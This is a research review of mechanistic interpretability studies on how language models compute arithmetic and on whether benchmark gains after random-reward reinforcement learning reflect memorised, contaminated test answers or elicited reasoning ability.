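In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure, such as column addition, or by recalling answers from training. They studied four open-weight models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Both numbers were at most 300, and the model could produce each answer as a single token.

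The researchers first looked for the circuit by taking the output of a single attention head or MLP layer on one arithmetic problem and patching it into the model's run on an unrelated problem. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they set everything outside this circuit to average values, its average faithfulness was 0.96. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the answer.

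To see what these neurons do, the researchers plotted each one's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. It therefore helps the model to answer 158 in the example above. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and describe five types:

| Type of rule | Example of when the neuron is active |
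|---|---|
| Range | The result lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

An algorithm then compared each neuron with each rule. If a rule fitted 1,000 sums, for instance, the algorithm took the 1,000 sums to which the neuron responded most strongly and counted how many fitted the rule. If at least 60% did, it labeled the neuron with that rule. For rules about results, the algorithm also took into account how much the neuron raised the logit of the right answer.

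The algorithm labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. That share is weaker evidence for broad rules than for narrow ones. Half of all sums have an even first number, so a neuron that ignored parity would still score about 0.5 on that rule, not far below the threshold.

### Disabling the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels by ablation. For each rule, they chose 100 sums that fitted it and 100 that didn't, and set all neurons labelled with that rule to zero. On sums that fitted the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. On the other sums, it usually fell by less.

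The researchers give two reasons why most of the accuracy survived. Some neurons fail to respond to sums that fit their rule, so disabling them doesn't affect those sums. Each sum also fits several rules, so if the neurons for results between 150 and 180 are disabled, neurons for even results could still favour 158.

In a second experiment, they disabled neurons from several of the rules that fitted a particular sum. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that did not fit it. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 fitting neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, both in the finished model and in earlier versions saved during training.

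The control is good because both sets consist of neurons that matter for arithmetic. But the researchers used the correct answer to decide which rules fitted a sum. Disabling neurons that raise the logit of 158 should make the model less likely to answer 158, whatever process activates them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these neurons promote the answer than that the model computes it using a collection of separate rules.

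Sums that the model got wrong had more fitting neurons on average than sums it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. A shortage of rules therefore does not explain the errors either.

### Separate rules or parts of a procedure?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly process in three models of similar size. In their account, a model represents each number as a position on several circles and along a line. On a circle with ten positions, for example, 8 and 18 share a position because they have the same last digit. The model adds two numbers by combining their positions, much as one adds hours on a clock.

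Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted this geometry to the activations and patched the fitted values into the model. For addition, the fitted values worked nearly as well as the real activations, so the geometry captures most of the information the model uses. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two positions, which is the addition itself.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to that step in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

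Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other MLP neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Both tests left the rest of the model intact, so the 28 neurons are sufficient only for this layer's contribution to addition.

The neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For 18 + 4, the groups indicate that the result is even, ends in 2 and leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 50. Together they single out 22 among the numbers below 100, but they cannot distinguish 22 from 122 because all six periods divide 100. The patching results fit this limit, since copying activations from a months question into a plain sum sometimes made the model's answer exactly 100 too high.

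The two accounts overlap. For example, a neuron that is active for even results follows a remainder rule in one account and belongs to the group with period 2 in the other. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly assigns neurons with simple rules to separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. Feucht and colleagues add evidence that the rules fit together, since they could predict how a sum copied from one task would change the answer in another. They showed this for one model and mostly small numbers.

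### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If a model uses the same neurons for plain arithmetic and for the arithmetic in word problems, a researcher can identify those neurons on plain arithmetic and then test their importance on a benchmark. That would avoid the circularity of choosing components by their effect on the benchmark. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama models for this overlap. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, short word problems and Python code, and searched for the most important neurons in each format separately.

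They then took the neurons that appeared on all three lists and ran two ablations in the later layers of Llama-3-8B:

- In the keep-only test, they set every other MLP neuron to its average value. For addition and subtraction, performance came close to the intact model's when the original lists held roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually.
- In the knockout test, they set only the shared neurons to their averages. Performance fell rapidly.

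Random sets of the same size did much worse in the keep-only test and had little effect in the knockout test. The shared neurons are therefore both necessary and sufficient for what these later MLP layers do. The researchers left intact attention and the earlier layers, which are needed to process the problem and bring the numbers together.

Naganna and colleagues also studied arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in both runs and fails because the activity in that circuit differs.

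The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Late in a successful run, these neurons already carry the answer, 158, so copying their values into the failed run can supply it regardless of why that run failed. Also, only 30.6% of shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the sets usually overlapped.

A larger change of format gave a less favourable result. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in number words. The circuit overlap below is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

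| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Each circuit contains the top 1% of MLP units, so an overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units in one circuit are also in the other. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005. The English circuit shares far more units with the digit circuit than chance would produce, but most of its units are different.

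Models whose circuits for English and digits overlapped more were more accurate in English (r = 0.75). A model almost always answered incorrectly on items for which it made little use of its digit circuit. Naganna and colleagues searched for neurons only on problems that the models solved, which may partly explain why they found more similarity between formats. De Varda and colleagues point out that finding shared units does not show which algorithm they carry out.

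### From plain sums to a benchmark score

All these experiments use calculations with a single short answer. Evidence that arithmetic components matter for a full benchmark is harder to interpret. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time and tested the model on 200 simple sums that required no written reasoning. Removing layers near the middle caused large losses, which corresponded to losses on GSM8K. Removing certain layers also severely lowered scores on a programming benchmark, so a whole layer is too large a unit to isolate arithmetic.

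Ablating even a single attention head can give results that are just as ambiguous. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling one selected head lowered a model's GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. In a second model, disabling a selected head lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%, but disabling one of three randomly chosen heads also lowered it by 45.4 points. The researchers did not check whether the damaged models still produced readable answers, and draw no conclusion from these results.

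Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* how much the form of an answer can matter. They compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards correct answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable directions called features, they found that training had mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as the breaks between steps.

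Adding these features to the original model's activations raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% under a grader that required a particular wrapper around the answer. The share of answers with the wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%. Accuracy changed only modestly under a grader that ignored formatting, so most of the improvement came from better formatting. Du and colleagues also found that ablating a small set of arithmetic features substantially lowered mathematical accuracy, while ablating formatting features or random ones had a negligible effect.

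### Loss curvature and rarely used directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the weights a model uses to recite memorised text from those it uses more generally, and then observed how benchmark scores changed. Arithmetic was not their initial focus.

Their method relies on the curvature of the loss: how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights change in a particular direction. Near a minimum, for a small step:

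rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of step)²

A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 in a direction with a curvature of 4, but by only 0.0002 in a direction with a curvature of 0.04, where the loss is nearly flat.

For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply in some directions, because a small change in the weights can destroy an exact recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 passages. One direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with ordinary grammar and has a curvature of 2 for every passage, so its average is 2. On average, the direction for the memorised passage looks much flatter than the one for grammar.

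Measuring curvature in every combination of directions would require a table with as many entries as the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC and edited each chosen weight matrix in four steps:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the activations that entered the matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. They split the matrix into components, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs.
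3. They estimated the curvature of each component as μ × λ. Here μ is the average squared strength of the input pattern, and λ is the average squared gradient along the output pattern.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

A component gets a low value if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if its output hardly affects the loss. The edit therefore removes directions that matter little on average, whether or not they hold memorised text.

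The researchers applied the edit to two of the three MLP weight matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. They chose the layers and the 60% threshold to suppress memorised text while preserving general performance. They did not select components by their effect on arithmetic, so the method did not guarantee a large loss in mathematics.

### A check with deliberately wrong labels

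With text, it is hard to tell whether a model has memorised an answer or worked it out, so Merullo and colleagues also tested an image classifier with 86 million weights. Before training, they gave random labels to 10% of the training images. The classifier could learn the wrong labels only by memorising them.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the memorised label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
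| Gives the true label for the same images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Correct on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The edit removed most of the memorised labels, and the classifier then recognised most of the pictures correctly. It still had the general ability, which the memorised labels had overridden. The check shows that the method can remove known memorised answers, but not that everything it removes is memorised.

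### What happened to the benchmark scores

In the language model, the edit reduced exact recitation of held-out training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The effect on other tasks varied widely. The table shows the share of the original score that remained on the benchmarks Merullo and colleagues selected for each category:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
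| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

General damage to the model could explain any one of these losses. The most useful control is BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses examples of memorised text to choose individual weights to disable. Both edits increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by similar amounts, from 19.0 to 22.8 for the curvature edit and to 23.6 for BalancedSubnet. But their effects on mathematics were very different.

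| Benchmark | Intact | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA, with source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |

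On MMLU-Pro, the curvature edit lowered the model's mathematics score by 7.6 points but did not lower its computer science score. Both subjects use multiple-choice questions, so trouble with the format cannot explain the difference. The share of the original score that the model retained understates the loss in mathematics, because some of that score could come from guessing. The questions usually have ten options, so guessing gets about 10%, and the model retained only about 44% of its advantage over guessing.

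The score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell by 13 points when the model had to answer from memory and by 4 when it could read the answer in a supplied text. The edit mainly damaged the model's recall of facts rather than its ability to understand questions.

The object counting result is less clear, because BalancedSubnet also lowered that score by 17 points. In the full results, the score also fell, from 70.8% to 62.4%, on a reasoning task that involves judging whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. Keeping track of the moves requires some adding, so this loss may also come from weaker arithmetic.

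In one GSM8K problem, the edited model set up the calculation correctly but got the sum wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both before and after the edit, the model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The correct sum is 260, which the model gave before the edit, but afterward it gave 220. Merullo and colleagues note that not all of the edited model's answers are this close to the original ones, so the example doesn't show how often a loss of arithmetic explains a wrong answer.

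Their example of an improvement is weaker. After the edit, the score rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not". In the example, the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as false, but it divides the expression in the wrong place and evaluates "False or not (True)" as true. The two mistakes cancel out, and the benchmark counts the answer as correct.

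### Memorised sums or precise calculation

Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic scores fell. The model may have memorised individual sums, in which case the edit removed them along with other memorised content. Or it may calculate the answers with precise components that it uses for little else. These components would have low average curvature because few tokens in a general sample of text are the results of sums.

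The researchers also found that performance tended to drop more after the edit on tasks that activated the low-curvature components more strongly. This supports the link between those components and arithmetic, but both explanations predict this result.

The edit impairs recall of some facts much more than others. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The model must have memorised both kinds of fact, so sensitivity to the edit seems to depend more on how widely the model uses something than on whether it is memorised. The loss in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised the sums.

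The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are hard to reconcile with a simple table of stored answers. One neuron responds to subtractions with any result between 150 and 180. There are 4,216 such subtractions among numbers up to 300, and a neuron that stored the answer to a single problem would respond to only one of them. But this evidence comes from other models, and OLMo-2 7B may do arithmetic differently.

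Comparing common and rare sums in the edited model would help distinguish the explanations. If the model had memorised sums the way it memorised facts, it should still answer frequent ones such as 25 + 25 more reliably than rare ones such as 67 + 48. If the edit damaged a calculation, the errors should follow the structure of that calculation, for instance by affecting one digit. The answer of 220 instead of 260 is wrong only in the tens place, which fits damage to a calculation, but one error is not enough to identify a pattern.

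### Whether rules of thumb count as calculation

Whether a set of numerical rules counts as a shortcut affects how to read a mathematics score. If it does, even a benchmark of plain sums may fail to measure arithmetic. Finding such rules inside a model does not count against the benchmark if they are a legitimate way to compute.

People use rules of this kind too. Someone who adds 47 and 38 may recall that 7 + 8 is 15, carry the 1, and check that the total should be a little under 90. Combining a last digit with an approximate size is a valid way to identify a number, and the groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues describe do something similar. Unlike recall of a leaked answer, the rules also use the numbers in the problem.

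Using learned rules may not count as calculation, because the rules may not cover every case. Column addition works for numbers of any length, whereas learned rules may fail outside the range covered in training. Even with small numbers, Llama-3-8B answered 97% of additions but only 84% of multiplications correctly in Nikankin and colleagues' tests. The steep losses on number words also suggest that a high score on digits is poor evidence of a general ability to add.

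Which of these considerations matters more depends on the claim the score has to support. A test of two-digit sums can support a claim about two-digit sums even if the model uses rules of thumb, but it can support a claim about arithmetic in general only if those rules also work for longer numbers and other formats.

GSM8K is a different case because Bean and colleagues describe its target as multi-step mathematical reasoning. On that reading, it is mainly meant to test whether a model can choose the right operations, and arithmetic is a supporting skill. A model that adds by rules of thumb could still have that ability. The larger problem for validity is that a model can plan a solution correctly but lose the point because of one arithmetic error, as the edited model did on the sheep problem.

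Small losses in arithmetic can greatly lower a score on multi-step problems. Suppose that a problem needs three sums, that the edit left planning intact, and that errors in the sums are independent. If the reliability of each sum fell to 87% of its original level, the score would fall to 0.87³, or 66%, of its original value. This is about what happened on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. Having a calculator evaluate every sum that the edited model writes down would test this explanation. If accuracy returned to about 67.5%, the points had been lost to calculation errors. If it stayed near 44.7%, the edit must also have damaged reading or planning.

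## Memorised answers: patching between versions of a model

A model can also get a mathematics problem right because it saw the answer during training. Contamination is the presence of test items in the training data, whether word for word, in paraphrase or in online discussions of the benchmark. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly because most developers do not publish their training data, so several groups have looked for signs of it inside the network. One group compared a model before and after a round of training that should have taught it nothing.

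### Gains from random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each training problem and a program gives each answer a reward, normally 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards at random instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

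Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had some way of reaching the correct answers it began giving after training. It may have memorised them, or it may already have been able to solve the problems and training merely got it to use that ability. Researchers call this second possibility elicitation.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that models had memorised answers. They gave models the first part of each test problem and checked whether the models completed the rest word for word. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the first 40% of a question about perfect powers, and it wrote out the rest, including the number 2²⁴, and then gave the right answer. The table shows how often two models exactly completed a problem from its first 60%.

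| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

The first row is hard to explain without contamination. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen answered 2.0% of the truncated problems correctly on LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model did.

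The case for elicitation starts from how easily Qwen's score changes. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapper around a prompt, greatly lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Interconnects' commentary *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* points to a change in method, as the share of answers that reason by writing code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

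The two explanations are compatible. A model that has stopped stumbling over the template might then recall some answers and work out others.

### How random rewards can have an effect

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one training step can change a token's probability. Wu and colleagues work through the arithmetic. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one. With random rewards and a limit of 20%, the average push on the token is:

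- upward if r is below 0.8
- zero if r is between 0.8 and 1.2
- downward if r is above 1.2

A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to trigger the downward push, which is impossible, so only the upward push can apply to it. A token that starts at 0.5 usually stays between 0.4 and 0.6, where the average push is zero. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already strongly favours. That could be a memorised answer or a habit of writing code, so we cannot use this mechanism to choose between the explanations.

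Problems that cannot have leaked provide a better test. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved its results steadily, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems that faded on 10-step ones. The researchers attribute the 5-step gains from random rewards to the model learning the format, and conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500.

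Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on newly generated problems in another model, OLMo-2-7B. They trained saved copies from different stages of its development on synthetic grade-school problems. One copy started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, because four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across twelve copies from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain.

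Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on the test problems. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can therefore improve greatly under random rewards without having seen the test items or practised on real problems. This does not show that Qwen improved on MATH-500 in the same way, but it means the gain alone is not evidence of contamination.

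### Comparing the two versions from the inside

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers in the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had retrained using spurious rewards. They treated MATH-500 and MinervaMath as contaminated and LiveMathBench as clean. Within each benchmark, they labelled items "leaked" if the model got them wrong before retraining and right afterwards, and "stable" if it got them right both times.

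After retraining, the model completed more of the truncated problems in the "leaked" group on MATH-500, but not on LiveMathBench. The researchers also measured perplexity, using the standard formula:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

If a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.5, its perplexity on that answer is 2. If the probability is 0.1, the perplexity is 10. As retraining with incorrect rewards continued, perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, perplexity rose on both.

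Yan and colleagues take the divergence as a sign that the model had begun to recall answers instead of reasoning. But perplexity on the full text also rose in the two comparison models, so the rise looks like a general side effect of this training. Perplexity on answers fell only in Qwen, and it would also fall if the model had become better at solving the problems.

They then used activation patching. They ran the original model, replaced its activations at one layer with those of the retrained model, and measured how much of the gain in accuracy this recovered. Patching MLP layers recovered much more than patching attention heads. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger the model to recall a memorised answer, and that the layers from 21 onward adapt its internal state to that answer. Llama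 and OLMo did not show this pattern.

Patching earlier layers worked about as well as patching layers 18 to 20, so the curve alone does not single out those layers. The researchers chose them partly because of a second test, in which they replaced parts of each MLP layer with average or random values and measured the shift in the output. For two of the three parts, the shift peaked around layers 21 and 22. The researchers took this peak to show where retraining had changed the weights most, but the test measures how much the output depends on those weights, not how much they changed.

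The Llama and OLMo comparisons provide limited evidence because retraining barely improved those models on the benchmarks, leaving almost no gain for a patch to recover. Qwen3-8B is a more informative comparison because its scores rose substantially after retraining. It too could complete truncated problems, yet its patching curve resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues suggest that it was less contaminated. If so, most of its gain came from something other than contamination, and the same source could account for part of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math.

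### Resetting layers

Yan and colleagues tested whether certain layers were necessary by restoring those layers' original MLP weights in the retrained model. They tested whether the same layers were sufficient by keeping the retrained weights only there and resetting the rest. The table shows accuracy on the "leaked" items.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
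| Retrained | 98% | 88% |
| Retrained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Retrained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 18–20 retrained | | 42% |
| Only layers 21–22 retrained | 80% | 32% |
| Only layers 18–22 retrained | | 46% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. These layers therefore contribute to the gain, but they are not sufficient for it, because keeping both groups of layers left the MinervaMath score below that of the original model. Yan and colleagues accept that the shortcut is partly distributed over other layers. They report resetting only these two groups, so it is unclear whether resetting three other layers would have lowered the scores as much.

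A more basic problem is that the "leaked" label is unreliable. The original model is supposed to have got every item with this label wrong, yet it scored 78% on those from MATH-500 in the first row. Yan and colleagues attribute this to contamination that was there before retraining. It also means that many of these items went from wrong to right simply because the model was run again under different conditions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained this way should at least beat what the original achieves with better prompts, which require no training.

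The sample is also small. Every score in the table is an even percentage, which would fit 50 items per benchmark. If so, resetting layers 18 to 20 reduced the number of correct answers by six on MATH-500 and eight on MinervaMath.

A supplementary test on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model gave a cleaner result. Resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on its 38 "leaked" MATH-500 items from 39.5% (15 right answers) to 2.6% (one).

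The resets changed almost nothing on "stable" items, and Yan and colleagues infer that real reasoning does not depend on these layers. But both versions of the model solve these items, so a mixture of the two would probably solve them too.

LiveMathBench is the better control. Accuracy on its "leaked" items, which cannot really have leaked, stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers reset. This favours their account, though there are probably few such items, since the retrained model solved only 21 of the benchmark's 100 problems in a later test. The "stable" items were more sensitive to the resets on this benchmark. The researchers attribute this reversal to differences between the two groups of items, but such differences could equally explain the results on the other benchmarks.

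### Scaling neurons

Yan and colleagues also tried to strengthen and weaken the supposed recall. In each layer they chose ten neurons that were highly active and promoted tokens from the correct answer, then multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. At layer 18, suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4 points. Scaling had no consistent effect on the clean benchmark.

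The researchers used the correct answer to choose the neurons, as Nikankin and colleagues did when ablating arithmetic rules, so amplifying those neurons should favour that answer even if the model never memorised it. Layer 18 also stands out less in the full results for all 28 layers. At one layer outside the proposed circuit, accuracy ranged from 40% to 57.5% depending on the scaling factor, a larger difference than the reported effect at layer 18.

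Two worked examples support different conclusions. The first asks for a + b when −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 and the solution has the form a < x < b. In the run that Yan and colleagues present as successful recall, the model correctly derives −1 < x < 5 and answers 4. In the failed run, it doesn't add 1 to the upper bound, gets −1 < x < 4, and answers 3. Both answers follow from the written work, so an algebra error explains the failure at least as well as a memory failure does. The researchers did find that some later layers still promoted "4" in the failed run, which might reflect a stored answer.

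The second example is an infinite sum of fractions made from Fibonacci numbers, and the correct answer is 2. With the neurons amplified, the model lists partial sums that rise past 2.5, then concludes that the sum converges to 2. That answer did not come from the partial sums. It could have come from memory, or from the amplification itself, since the neurons were chosen because they promote "2".

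In the last experiment, the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons only when a classifier reading the activations at layer 19 flagged an item as suspicious. It flagged 79 of 128 "leaked" MATH-500 items, and accuracy on the whole group fell from 100% to 85.2%, a loss of 19 answers. The classifier flagged no items on three newer benchmarks, where scores did not change, and three items on a fourth, where the score fell by one point. These results show that the classifier rarely raises false alarms, but they provide little evidence about whether the suppression would harm ordinary reasoning.

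Even if the model memorised all 19 of the answers it lost, it may have worked out the 109 it kept, or recalled them through parts of the network that the intervention did not change.

### Can patching tell recall from elicitation?

Patching between the two versions shows where the retrained model's activations differ in a way that affects its answers, but not what the difference is. If retraining had only taught the model to handle the template or to write code more often, some layers would carry that change, and patching their activations into the original model would also reproduce the gain.

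Yan and colleagues accept that elicitation probably explains the small improvement on LiveMathBench. The same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which suggests the gains came from better formatting or latent ability. That benefit would not be limited to clean benchmarks, so some of the "leaked" items on MATH-500 probably improved for the same reason.

In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems, about the same share as on the clean benchmarks. Yet resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered its score by more points on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. Either the model had learned MinervaMath answers in some form that the completion test misses, or these layers do something other than recall leaked answers.

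Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by rewriting each "leaked" problem with new numbers and testing every version of the model, including those with reset layers, on the original and rewritten problems. If retraining had mainly helped the model recall answers, the gain should appear only on the original problems, and resetting layers 18 to 20 should lower only that score. If retraining had elicited an ability to solve the problems, the gain and the effect of the resets should be similar on both sets.

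### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, came closer to such a design. They asked whether the activations contain a general signal for recalling as opposed to reasoning. GPT-4o rated each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning). In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers then computed:

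direction = mean activation on reasoning questions − mean activation on memory questions

They took the activations at the last token of each question. In Llama-3-8B, a question's position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed. To intervene, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations, positive for reasoning questions and negative for memory questions. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K. In Mistral-7B, both scores rose by only about one point.

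Hong and colleagues suspected that some errors occur because a model is in the wrong mode. They collected 184 questions that Llama-3-8B had answered incorrectly and on which its activation did not match GPT-4o's rating. One asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. GPT-4o had rated this as a memory question, but Llama's activation was on the reasoning side, and it reasoned that the wave would travel at a quarter of the original speed. When the researchers moved the activation to the memory side, the model correctly answered that the speed does not change. Across the 184 questions, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.21.

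The score starts at 0 because the set contains only questions the model got wrong. Any intervention that changed some answers could only raise the score, and a few of the new answers would be right by luck. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction would show how many answers become right this way. Taken at face value, the result means about 39 errors disappeared and 145 remained. Being in the wrong mode therefore explains at most a minority of errors, even among questions chosen because the mode seemed wrong.

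When the researchers pushed activations away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic, an altered version of GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself. A slight push even raised the GSM8K score a little. One would expect this if the models partly recall GSM8K answers, but the evidence is indirect, because the altered problems may also be somewhat harder, which would make performance on them easier to disrupt.

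### Storing an answer and using it

Other researchers try to detect contamination by reading activations without changing them. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9, which shows how early the model settles on an answer. It then trains a small neural network to distinguish contaminated items from clean ones by this pattern. The model tended to settle on an answer earlier when an item was contaminated.

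For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the detector flagged 89.4% of contaminated items and 5.6% of clean ones. Its detection rate fell to 56.2% on rephrased items, but checking whether the model could complete the text detected only 18.3%.

The labels limit what these figures show. He and colleagues counted an item as contaminated if the model could complete it exactly, and took their clean items from other benchmarks, including MinervaMath, which Yan and colleagues treat as contaminated. The detector may partly have learned to tell easy problems from hard ones, since a model could also reach an answer early because the problem is easy. The detector classed 94.9% of the mathematics questions in MMLU as previously seen, and the model's accuracy was 33 points higher on those than on the rest, a gap that either memorisation or easier questions would produce.

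A training experiment avoids this problem by testing the same items before and after exposure. He et al. fine-tuned a model on the items until it could complete 78.5% of them exactly, up from 17.8%. The detector then flagged 45.1% of them, up from 2.2%. Exposure does change the pattern, but the model could reproduce at least a third of the items without the detector flagging them.

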